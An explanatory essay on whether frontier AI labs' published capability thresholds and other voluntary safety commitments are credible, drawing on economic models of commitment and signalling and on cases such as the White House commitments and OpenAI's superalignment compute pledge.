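# Do AI Labs' Capability Thresholds Hold When They Become Costly? Credible and Cheap Safety Commitments

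## What does a lab promise when it publishes a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which an AI developer says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. Developers set these thresholds in published safety frameworks, which also describe their tests, safeguards and decision rules. The frameworks apply to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to a narrow class of very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

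The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares other kinds of threshold in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A compute threshold is based on how much computing power went into training. This is easy to measure, but a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold caps the estimated probability of a given harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but AI developers have no comparable history of failures from which to estimate that probability. Most frameworks use capability thresholds because ability is easier to measure than risk and is a better indicator of danger than training compute.

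A lab that publishes a capability threshold promises that if a model can do X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that the lab will delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which calls these promises "if-then commitments", is the fullest early statement of the idea. Karnofsky was also an advocate for it. He had worked on the concept in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it.

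### One threshold, from test to delay

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A model that could act as an expert adviser would mean that lack of expertise no longer stopped everyone else.

Karnofsky defines a threshold using a hypothetical malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The companies' definitions are less precise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI sets it at "meaningful" assistance to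 novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither definition contains a number, so someone at the company has to decide what counts as significant or meaningful.

The lab then tests whether a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody can run the direct experiment, because it would mean producing and releasing a weapon. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute and compare those who have the model's help with those who do not, but such studies are slow and expensive. The most common tests are much simpler, such as sets of biology questions. They are deliberately easier than the real task, so a poor score is some evidence that the model would make a poor adviser, but researchers can conclude little from a good score. OpenAI's framework therefore has two tiers. The first consists of automated tests, with scores set in advance that indicate a model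 may have crossed the threshold. The second consists of "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or expert probing, which can follow. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, since a refusal would hide the ability, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later extract.

A company also needs a warning level, because a model may keep improving between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) measured improvement in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set its tests to trigger while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model at effective compute C falls just short of triggering the test, the next test comes at 4C and the danger begins at about 6C, which leaves a safety margin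 of a factor of 1.5. That margin depends on setting the factor of six correctly for an ability no model has yet shown. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would instead have to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, or act as though the model had crossed it.

A model that crosses the threshold needs two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help. Under Anthropic's 2025 standard, they included several layers of refusals and monitoring, attacks by hired experts to find gaps (red-teaming), and quick fixes when someone found a way around the restrictions. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and other non-state attackers, but not state programmes that target Anthropic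 specifically. Anthropic expected the security work alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, and the safeguards could also delay releases.

Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company consults on changes to the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the outcome. At both companies, the people who make the decision are also responsible for the business, which a delay would hurt.

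If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to wait. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would pause training when a test triggered and, if the model turned out to be close to the dangerous level, would not resume until the security measures were in place. If a model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. The 2025 version added a softer first step of interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to build, such as blocking some answers or isolating the weights on a separate network. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, which it said "should rarely be necessary". It would still pause the training of any equally or more capable model until it met the security standard. Google DeepMind's first framework, as Karnofsky quotes it, similarly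 said the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols".

### Where the practice came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed the general scheme in 2023, and Anthropic was the first to adopt it, on 19 September of that year. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. It called the requirements for the next level of models "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training. These are the company's own statements, made before it had to make any such sacrifice, but they show that it considered the cost of a pause from the start.

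OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It named "Critical Capability Levels" but, as Karnofsky points out, did not tie each level to particular safeguards, so the company would choose safeguards case by case.

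The practice spread well beyond these three companies that same month. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Four more companies joined later.

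METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most recent full count, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six Seoul signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

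Of the twelve frameworks METR examined, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three parts of a complete if-then commitment. All twelve provided for their own revision, and companies do revise them. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, including a major rewrite in February 2026, after METR's count.

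### The levels in use

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. An ASL-1 model plainly poses no risk of catastrophe; Anthropic's example was a system that only plays chess. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous ability but is too unreliable to be useful to an attacker in practice. ASL-3 covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of acting autonomously. In 2023 Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

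Strictly, an ASL is a set of safeguards, although people also speak of "an ASL-3 model". By 2025 Anthropic had given the thresholds separate names, such as CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model that crossed CBRN-3 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves the safety levels to an appendix.

OpenAI dropped its two lower grades in 2025 and kept High and Critical. High mainly governs release. A High model needs tighter security during development and adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. Critical governs development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The table gives the 2025 definitions for weapons and cyberattacks.

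| Level | Ability that triggers it | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using such weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers |
| CBRN-4 (Anthropic) | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 safeguards, with details to follow |
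| High, biological and chemical (OpenAI) | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Critical, biological and chemical (OpenAI) | Enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
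| High, cyber (OpenAI) | Automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically | As for High above, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Critical, cyber (OpenAI) | Building working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devising and carrying out new attack strategies from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

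The commitments at the upper levels are the most demanding, and they were also the least finished. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 safeguards. OpenAI's halt would last until OpenAI itself had specified what a Critical model needs, and the company said it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. These gaps soon mattered, because on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, one of its upcoming models.

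### Restraint, example and template

A published threshold can restrain the lab that publishes it, as an internal rule about when to train and release models. It can also give rivals a standard to copy and lawmakers a template. Anthropic listed versions of all three purposes in its 2025 policy.

There is good evidence that companies copy one another. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI credited earlier responsible scaling policies and encouraged others in the industry to adopt similar approaches. In the 2025 version, it acknowledged that two of its internal reports paralleled Anthropic's and that a Meta framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

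Lawmakers have used the template too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit both sets of rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

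Restraint is harder to establish, and a threshold can fail to restrain its company while serving its other purposes well. Suppose a company publishes a threshold, two rivals copy it, a legislature writes the practice into law, and the company then abandons the threshold because it would delay a profitable release. The rivals' thresholds and the law would still be in place. The spread of frameworks is therefore weak evidence that any one of them restrains the company that wrote it.

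*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found the commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted fuller frameworks from five large developers as legal deadlines approached, but judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Both reviews assess what the frameworks say. A vague framework may still restrain a company whose leaders take it seriously, and a company may abandon a precise one, so what companies do when a model reaches a threshold is better evidence.

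According to Karnofsky, if-then commitments appealed partly because people who disagreed about the future could both accept them. People who expected dangerous abilities soon would get safeguards soon, while those who thought such abilities were remote were agreeing to little more than testing. When he wrote in 2024, even the best models did not seem close to the threshold for helping novices make weapons. In 2025, several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and they released those models with additional safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Karnofsky had warned that voluntary commitments should not, in the long run, be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. What does a company do when the safeguards it promised become expensive?

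## What makes a commitment more than a cheap promise?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a definition of commitment from economics and political science that applies well to AI labs. Actors make a commitment when they bind themselves to a course of action, so that they either cannot go back on it or would lose something if they did. The commitment is credible if others believe they will follow through. By this definition, a lab that publishes a capability threshold has made a commitment only if it would lose something by abandoning the threshold.

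### Binding oneself

In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. Declaring $16,000 to be his final offer achieves little, because the seller knows that he would rather pay more than lose the house. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes $16,000 the most he is willing to pay, so the seller can believe that the offer is final.

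Schelling also saw that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so the bet binds the buyer only while the third party is hard to reach. A lab can revise its own safety framework, so if it finds a threshold too burdensome, it can release itself without negotiating with anyone.

That leaves reputation, which Schelling thought was sometimes the only means of commitment available. A pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can see both the original position and what the person finally did. It also needs precise terms. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound economic policies and less to the others. But it had not settled how much each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could have checked whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the announcement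 was not very believable. Capability thresholds that depend on "significant" or "meaningful" help have the same weakness. If a company decides that its model's help is not significant, outsiders have no agreed baseline for disputing that.

Schelling wrote mainly about threats, and someone whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. A lab's threshold is instead a promise about what the lab will do when its models become more capable. The lab is trying to make them more capable, so the promise will apply if its research goes well.

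### Why an honest promise can fail

A lab might break such a promise even if its leaders meant it when they made it and their values have not changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a paper on government policy. Suppose a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, and says it will not build dams to protect anyone who does. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build on the flood plain anyway and the government then builds the dams.

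Patents raise the same problem. A government promises them to encourage invention, but once a new product exists, society would be better off if everyone could copy it freely. A government that always did what was best at that moment would therefore cancel the patent. Inventors would foresee this and invent less.

Economists call this time inconsistency. In both examples, people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, and the best plan takes this effect into account. But by tomorrow people have already acted, so a government that chooses afresh no longer has a reason to consider the effect. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this can happen even when the government is neither stupid nor short-sighted, and concluded that policymakers should follow rules rather than choose case by case.

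A capability threshold fits this pattern. A lab that publishes one may soon gain recruits who care about safety, trust from customers and goodwill from lawmakers. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the lab already has these benefits, but the losses from delay are still to come. Reasonable executives could therefore make the promise in good faith and later find that breaking it is their best option. Evidence of sincerity, such as a chief executive's long record of concern about AI risk, suggests that the lab meant the promise when it made it, but is a much weaker guide to what the lab will want to do later.

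### What words alone can convey

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can enforce. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises this literature as finding that such talk may be "babbling", which listeners rightly ignore, or may be informative if the speaker and listener have similar enough interests.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how the second case is possible. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. The sender reports only a rough range in which the truth lies, and communication can be more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

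Suppose a lab knows how risky its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to match the risk. The lab mostly agrees, but would like them to be 10 points less strict. If the regulator took the lab's report at face value, a lab whose model had a risk of 60 would report 50, so the regulator cannot trust exact numbers.

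The lab can still truthfully say "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at 70. The regulator sets safeguards at 35, the middle of the range from 0 to 70, when it hears "low", and at 85 when it hears "high". A lab with a risk of exactly 70 would like safeguards of 60, which is 25 points from either level, so it has no reason to prefer either message. A lab with a lower risk does better by saying "low" and one with a higher risk by saying "high", so both tell the truth.

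If the lab wants safeguards b points lighter than the regulator does, the dividing line is at 50 + 2b. Once b reaches 25, the line is at 100 and every lab says "low" whatever its risk, so the regulator learns nothing.

Published thresholds can be informative even if nobody can enforce them. A lab has its own reasons to worry about theft of its model's weights or terrorists using its products, so it is probably honest about which dangers it takes seriously. Its interests diverge most from the public's over whether it would give up revenue or its lead over rivals, so its promises are the weakest evidence on that point.

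### Paying now and paying later

A speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can become more believable by making the message costly. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways political leaders do this. They can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands by taking a public position, so that domestic voters and political rivals will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

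Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes seem to bluff, which his model could not explain. Slantchev (2005) offered one explanation in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens next, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. When Slantchev included both effects in a single model, bluffing became possible.

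*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four to AI. The table gives Quek's definitions and CSET's examples.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing models |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investments in models that are easier to interpret |
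| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it goes back on its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |

On this scheme, a capability threshold is an attempt to tie the lab's hands. But when a lab publishes its framework, outsiders cannot easily tell a binding commitment from cheap talk, because either way they see a document that took little effort to produce. The two differ in what would happen to the lab if it backed down, which the document itself does not settle.

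Sunk costs are easier to see, but they don't by themselves give a lab a reason to keep its promise. If a lab has spent $100 million on security, that money is gone whether or not the lab delays its next model. The spending matters later only if it makes the promise easier to keep, for example because the lab has already built most of the protections it would otherwise have to wait for.

### A condition for keeping a promise

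If a model crosses a threshold before the promised safeguards are ready, the lab has to choose between waiting and going ahead.

Let C be the cost of honouring the promise, such as the revenue and lead time that the lab would lose by waiting. Let s be the benefit of safety to the lab itself, including a lower chance of a disaster that would ruin its own business. If the lab waits, it ends up with s − C. If it goes ahead, outsiders notice the breach with probability p, and the lab then suffers a loss L. On average it ends up with −pL. The lab does at least as well by waiting if s − C ≥ −pL, which means

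C ≤ s + pL

The right-hand side is the highest cost at which a self-interested lab will still keep its promise. For illustration, in millions of dollars, if s is 50, p is 0.8 and L is 200, this ceiling is 50 + 160 = 210. The lab will accept a delay that costs 200, but not one that costs 1,000. Better monitoring alone would not change that, because the ceiling would rise only to 250 even if outsiders were certain to notice a breach. If p stayed at 0.8, L would have to be almost 1,190 for the lab to accept a cost of 1,000.

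A lab probably benefits much less from its own safety measures than everyone does together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier, but counts only its share of the danger it adds by moving faster, which is a third when there are three labs. In the model's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common limit on each lab's research computing power would stretch this to 69 months. Restraint by one lab would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

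These figures describe a scenario and do not show that real labs are racing at this speed, because Gan took the 18 months from an existing forecast and adjusted the strength of competition in the model to fit. But the reason s is small does not depend on this calibration. A lab that delays bears all the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public.

Self-interest can still be enough if the danger is great. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can each advance at any speed from a pause to a full race, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is intermediate, the firms may settle into either racing or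 pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Their formulas also show when two evenly matched firms would both be better off keeping pace with safety than racing forever. Suppose that racing in step would make each firm's profits grow by 30 percent a year, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Keeping to the pace of safety would then cut profit growth to 15 percent a year. Both firms gain from giving up those 15 points of growth if racing carries a disaster rate of more than about 15 percent a year. Even then, each firm has to resist the temptation to pull ahead while the other waits.

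That temptation grows if rivals cannot see what a firm is doing, so p, the chance that outsiders notice a breach, also matters. When Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, pacing became harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival could respond. Labs do use models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not know when one has crossed a threshold. Vague wording also makes outsiders less likely to recognise a breach. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the example, the ceiling drops from 210 to 130.

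The loss that follows a breach may also be small. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that AI labs revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally. When Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, in ways that some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. Employees, customers and investors could still react, so L was not necessarily zero. But if a lab can rewrite a threshold before a model reaches it, these groups may see the change as an ordinary update and react less strongly than to an open breach. If this reduces L from 200 to 50, the ceiling falls to 90.

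Much of L is future trust. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because both sides expect to make more agreements later, and value those more than what they could gain by cheating now. This incentive is weaker for a lab that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry. Its leaders may care much more about winning than about whether governments will believe them in ten years.

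### What a kept promise reveals

The condition above concerns a lab's incentives. Outsiders also want to know what sort of lab they are dealing with, and can learn about this from its behaviour. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that researchers often confused commitment with signalling until Fearon distinguished them. A promise may change what a lab does, reveal what the lab is like, or both.

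Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be reliable, meaning it will nearly always keep its word, or opportunistic, meaning it keeps its word when doing so benefits it. Imagine 100 labs of each type, all making a promise that is easy to keep. If 98 of the reliable labs and 90 of the opportunists keep it, then 98 of the 188 labs that kept the promise are reliable. Seeing a lab keep the promise therefore raises the observer's estimate that it is reliable only from 50 to about 52 percent.

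Now suppose they all make a costly promise, and 90 of the reliable labs keep it but only 20 of the opportunists do. Of the 110 labs that kept it, 90 are reliable, so the observer's estimate for those labs rises from 50 to 82 percent. Of the 90 that broke it, only 10 are reliable, so the estimate for them falls to 11 percent.

| | Chance that the lab is reliable if it keeps the promise | Chance that it is reliable if it breaks the promise |
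|---|---|---|
| Cheap promise | 52% | 17% |
| Costly promise | 82% | 11% |

These rates are also illustrative, but they show why a long list of kept promises can be misleading. If each cheap promise were an independent test, a lab would have to keep eighteen of them to provide as much evidence as one costly promise. But the tests are unlikely to be independent. An opportunist with a ceiling of 210 will keep every promise that costs less than that, for the same reason each time, so the eighteenth kept promise adds very little evidence to the first. The observer learns much more from a kept promise that costs more than an opportunist would pay.

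Outsiders rarely know what a promise cost the lab. The lab knows more than they do about how much revenue it gave up and whether the model would have been ready anyway, and it would like them to think it made a large sacrifice. Its own account of that sacrifice is therefore cheap talk too, unless someone outside the company can check it.

Experiments suggest that people discount low-cost signals. Quek tested how credible people found signals with four kinds of cost. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, but a high-cost signal was much more credible. The exception was reducible costs, where even a low cost made a signal more credible. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected their judgments of a leader's resolve.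 Both studies were about disputes between states, and they measured whether people believed the signals, not how often senders kept their word.

### Does a threshold matter before it binds?

A threshold binds when it makes a lab do something it would not otherwise have done. Until then, it may not constrain the lab at all. A threshold far above the ability of any current model seems much like a speed limit of 200 kilometres per hour for a lorry that can only do 100. A lab also shows no restraint by respecting a threshold if it would have added the same safeguards anyway.

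One reply is that a threshold may change a lab's budgets and plans well before any model reaches it. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports this, since it depends on people acting on the policies they expect. They suspected, for example, that oil companies were investing less in new sources because the companies expected government price controls. A lab that expects to need stronger security next year has a similar reason to start hiring security engineers now.

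Using the earlier figures, suppose that honouring a threshold will cost the lab 1,000 if it does nothing in advance. If it spends 40 on preparation, the later cost will be only 150, because most of the safeguards will be ready and the delay will be short. Preparing and then keeping the promise therefore costs the lab 190 and brings 50 in safety benefits, for a net cost of 140. If the lab doesn't prepare, it will break the promise when the time comes, which costs it 160 on average. The lab therefore prepares, which it would not have done without the promise, because it could have gone ahead at no cost.

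The threshold had already constrained the lab in an earlier budget by changing how it spent its money. When the model finally crosses the threshold, the delay is short and fairly cheap, so someone who looked only at that moment might think the threshold had hardly mattered. The original claim is right that a threshold has to change something to count as a constraint, but wrong that the change must come when a model crosses it.

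But the lab prepares only because it expects a breach to be expensive. Suppose it thinks it could quietly rewrite the threshold, which would lower L from 200 to 50. Breaking the promise would then cost 40 on average, while preparing and keeping it would cost 140. The lab would not prepare, and when the model arrived, keeping the promise would cost the full 1,000 and look unreasonable. The lab would be like the people who build on the flood plain because they expect the government to rescue them. Advance preparation therefore cannot make up for a promise that nobody inside the company expects it to keep.

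A lab might also prepare for other reasons, such as to protect its weights from competitors or to satisfy customers who ask about security. Spending on safeguards is evidence of the threshold's influence only if the lab would have spent less, or spent later, without it. The best comparison would be with a similar lab that had made no such promise.

Schelling suggested a way to make preparation easier to see. He thought that threats and promises were often more believable when they could be divided into small steps than when they had to be carried out all at once. He noted that universities set frequent exams partly so that a student's failure does not depend on a single decision at the end of a course. A lab could likewise promise to complete specific security work by set dates, long before it expected a model to reach the threshold. Each of these promises would be fairly easy to keep, so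 keeping one would reveal little about how the lab would behave under pressure. But it would also leave less work to do when a model reached the threshold, which would make the harder promise easier to keep.

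## Do companies keep voluntary promises once they cost something?

Models first reached capability thresholds in 2025, so companies have a longer record on other voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and report publicly on what the models could do. The White House attached no penalties and set up no system for checking whether the companies complied.

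### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. For example, to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

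The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
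|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Public reporting on abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

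The best score is high partly because half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and most of those companies got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Weight security has two figures because Palantir gets zero in the paper's text and full marks in its table of scores. Weight security ranks last with either figure.

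The scores don't show whether companies neglected the commitments that cost the most. Weight security scored badly and is one of the more expensive commitments, judging by the staff that Anthropic expected to need for its own, stricter ASL-3 standard. But rewards for reporting flaws scored almost as badly, with eight companies at zero, and a large company can run a modest reward scheme cheaply. Wang and colleagues did not measure costs, and there are other possible explanations for the low scores. Companies may keep quiet about their security, and some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

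The commitment on public reporting offers a more suggestive comparison. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only five reported safety evaluations. Publishing either costs little once a company has the results, though a company that had run no safety evaluations would first have to pay for them. The difference fits the idea that companies more readily keep promises that also serve their business, but it is not evidence that they abandon promises when keeping them becomes more expensive.

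Scoring public documents has other limits. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when they did contradictory things elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the commitments were binding, because a company might have done the same things without them.

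OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research, but that yes-or-no indicator also doesn't measure how much research a company funds. OpenAI had made a separate, numerical promise about that amount.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was forming a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Keeping this promise would leave less compute for products.

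The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew to five times that amount, the pledged share would be 4 percent of the new total. The wording also left open when the research would receive the computing power. In a Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quoted a source who said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

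Kahn spoke to about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20 percent, however the promise was interpreted. They said it got a much smaller share in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior executives routinely refused. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it.

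Two former OpenAI employees supported the main point under their own names. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Five senators then asked the company, in a letter that Senator Brian Schatz's office published, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating. OpenAI replied at the end of July 2024 that it would continue to uphold its promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the promise as covering "safety-related research over multiple years". OpenAI added that the commitment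 had always been for safety efforts across the company, not for one team.

The original announcement partly supports this reply, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and described that work as additional to its existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. If any safety research now counts, OpenAI could keep the promise with work it needed to do anyway to sell its products.

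The sources agree closely enough to conclude that OpenAI probably denied the team the resources that most readers of the announcement would have expected it to get. It is harder to establish that OpenAI literally broke its promise, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and other teams' work may count. In terms of the keeping condition in the previous section, the vague wording lowered the chance that outsiders could identify a breach. OpenAI still lost respected researchers and faced questions from Congress, but neither penalty restored the team, and OpenAI could answer the senators by restating the promise in broader terms.

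### A voluntary code for chemical plants

The American chemical industry faced a similar trust problem in the 1980s. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

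In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared companies that took part in an industry programme with companies that did not. They concluded that opportunism could overcome even a powerful programme, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

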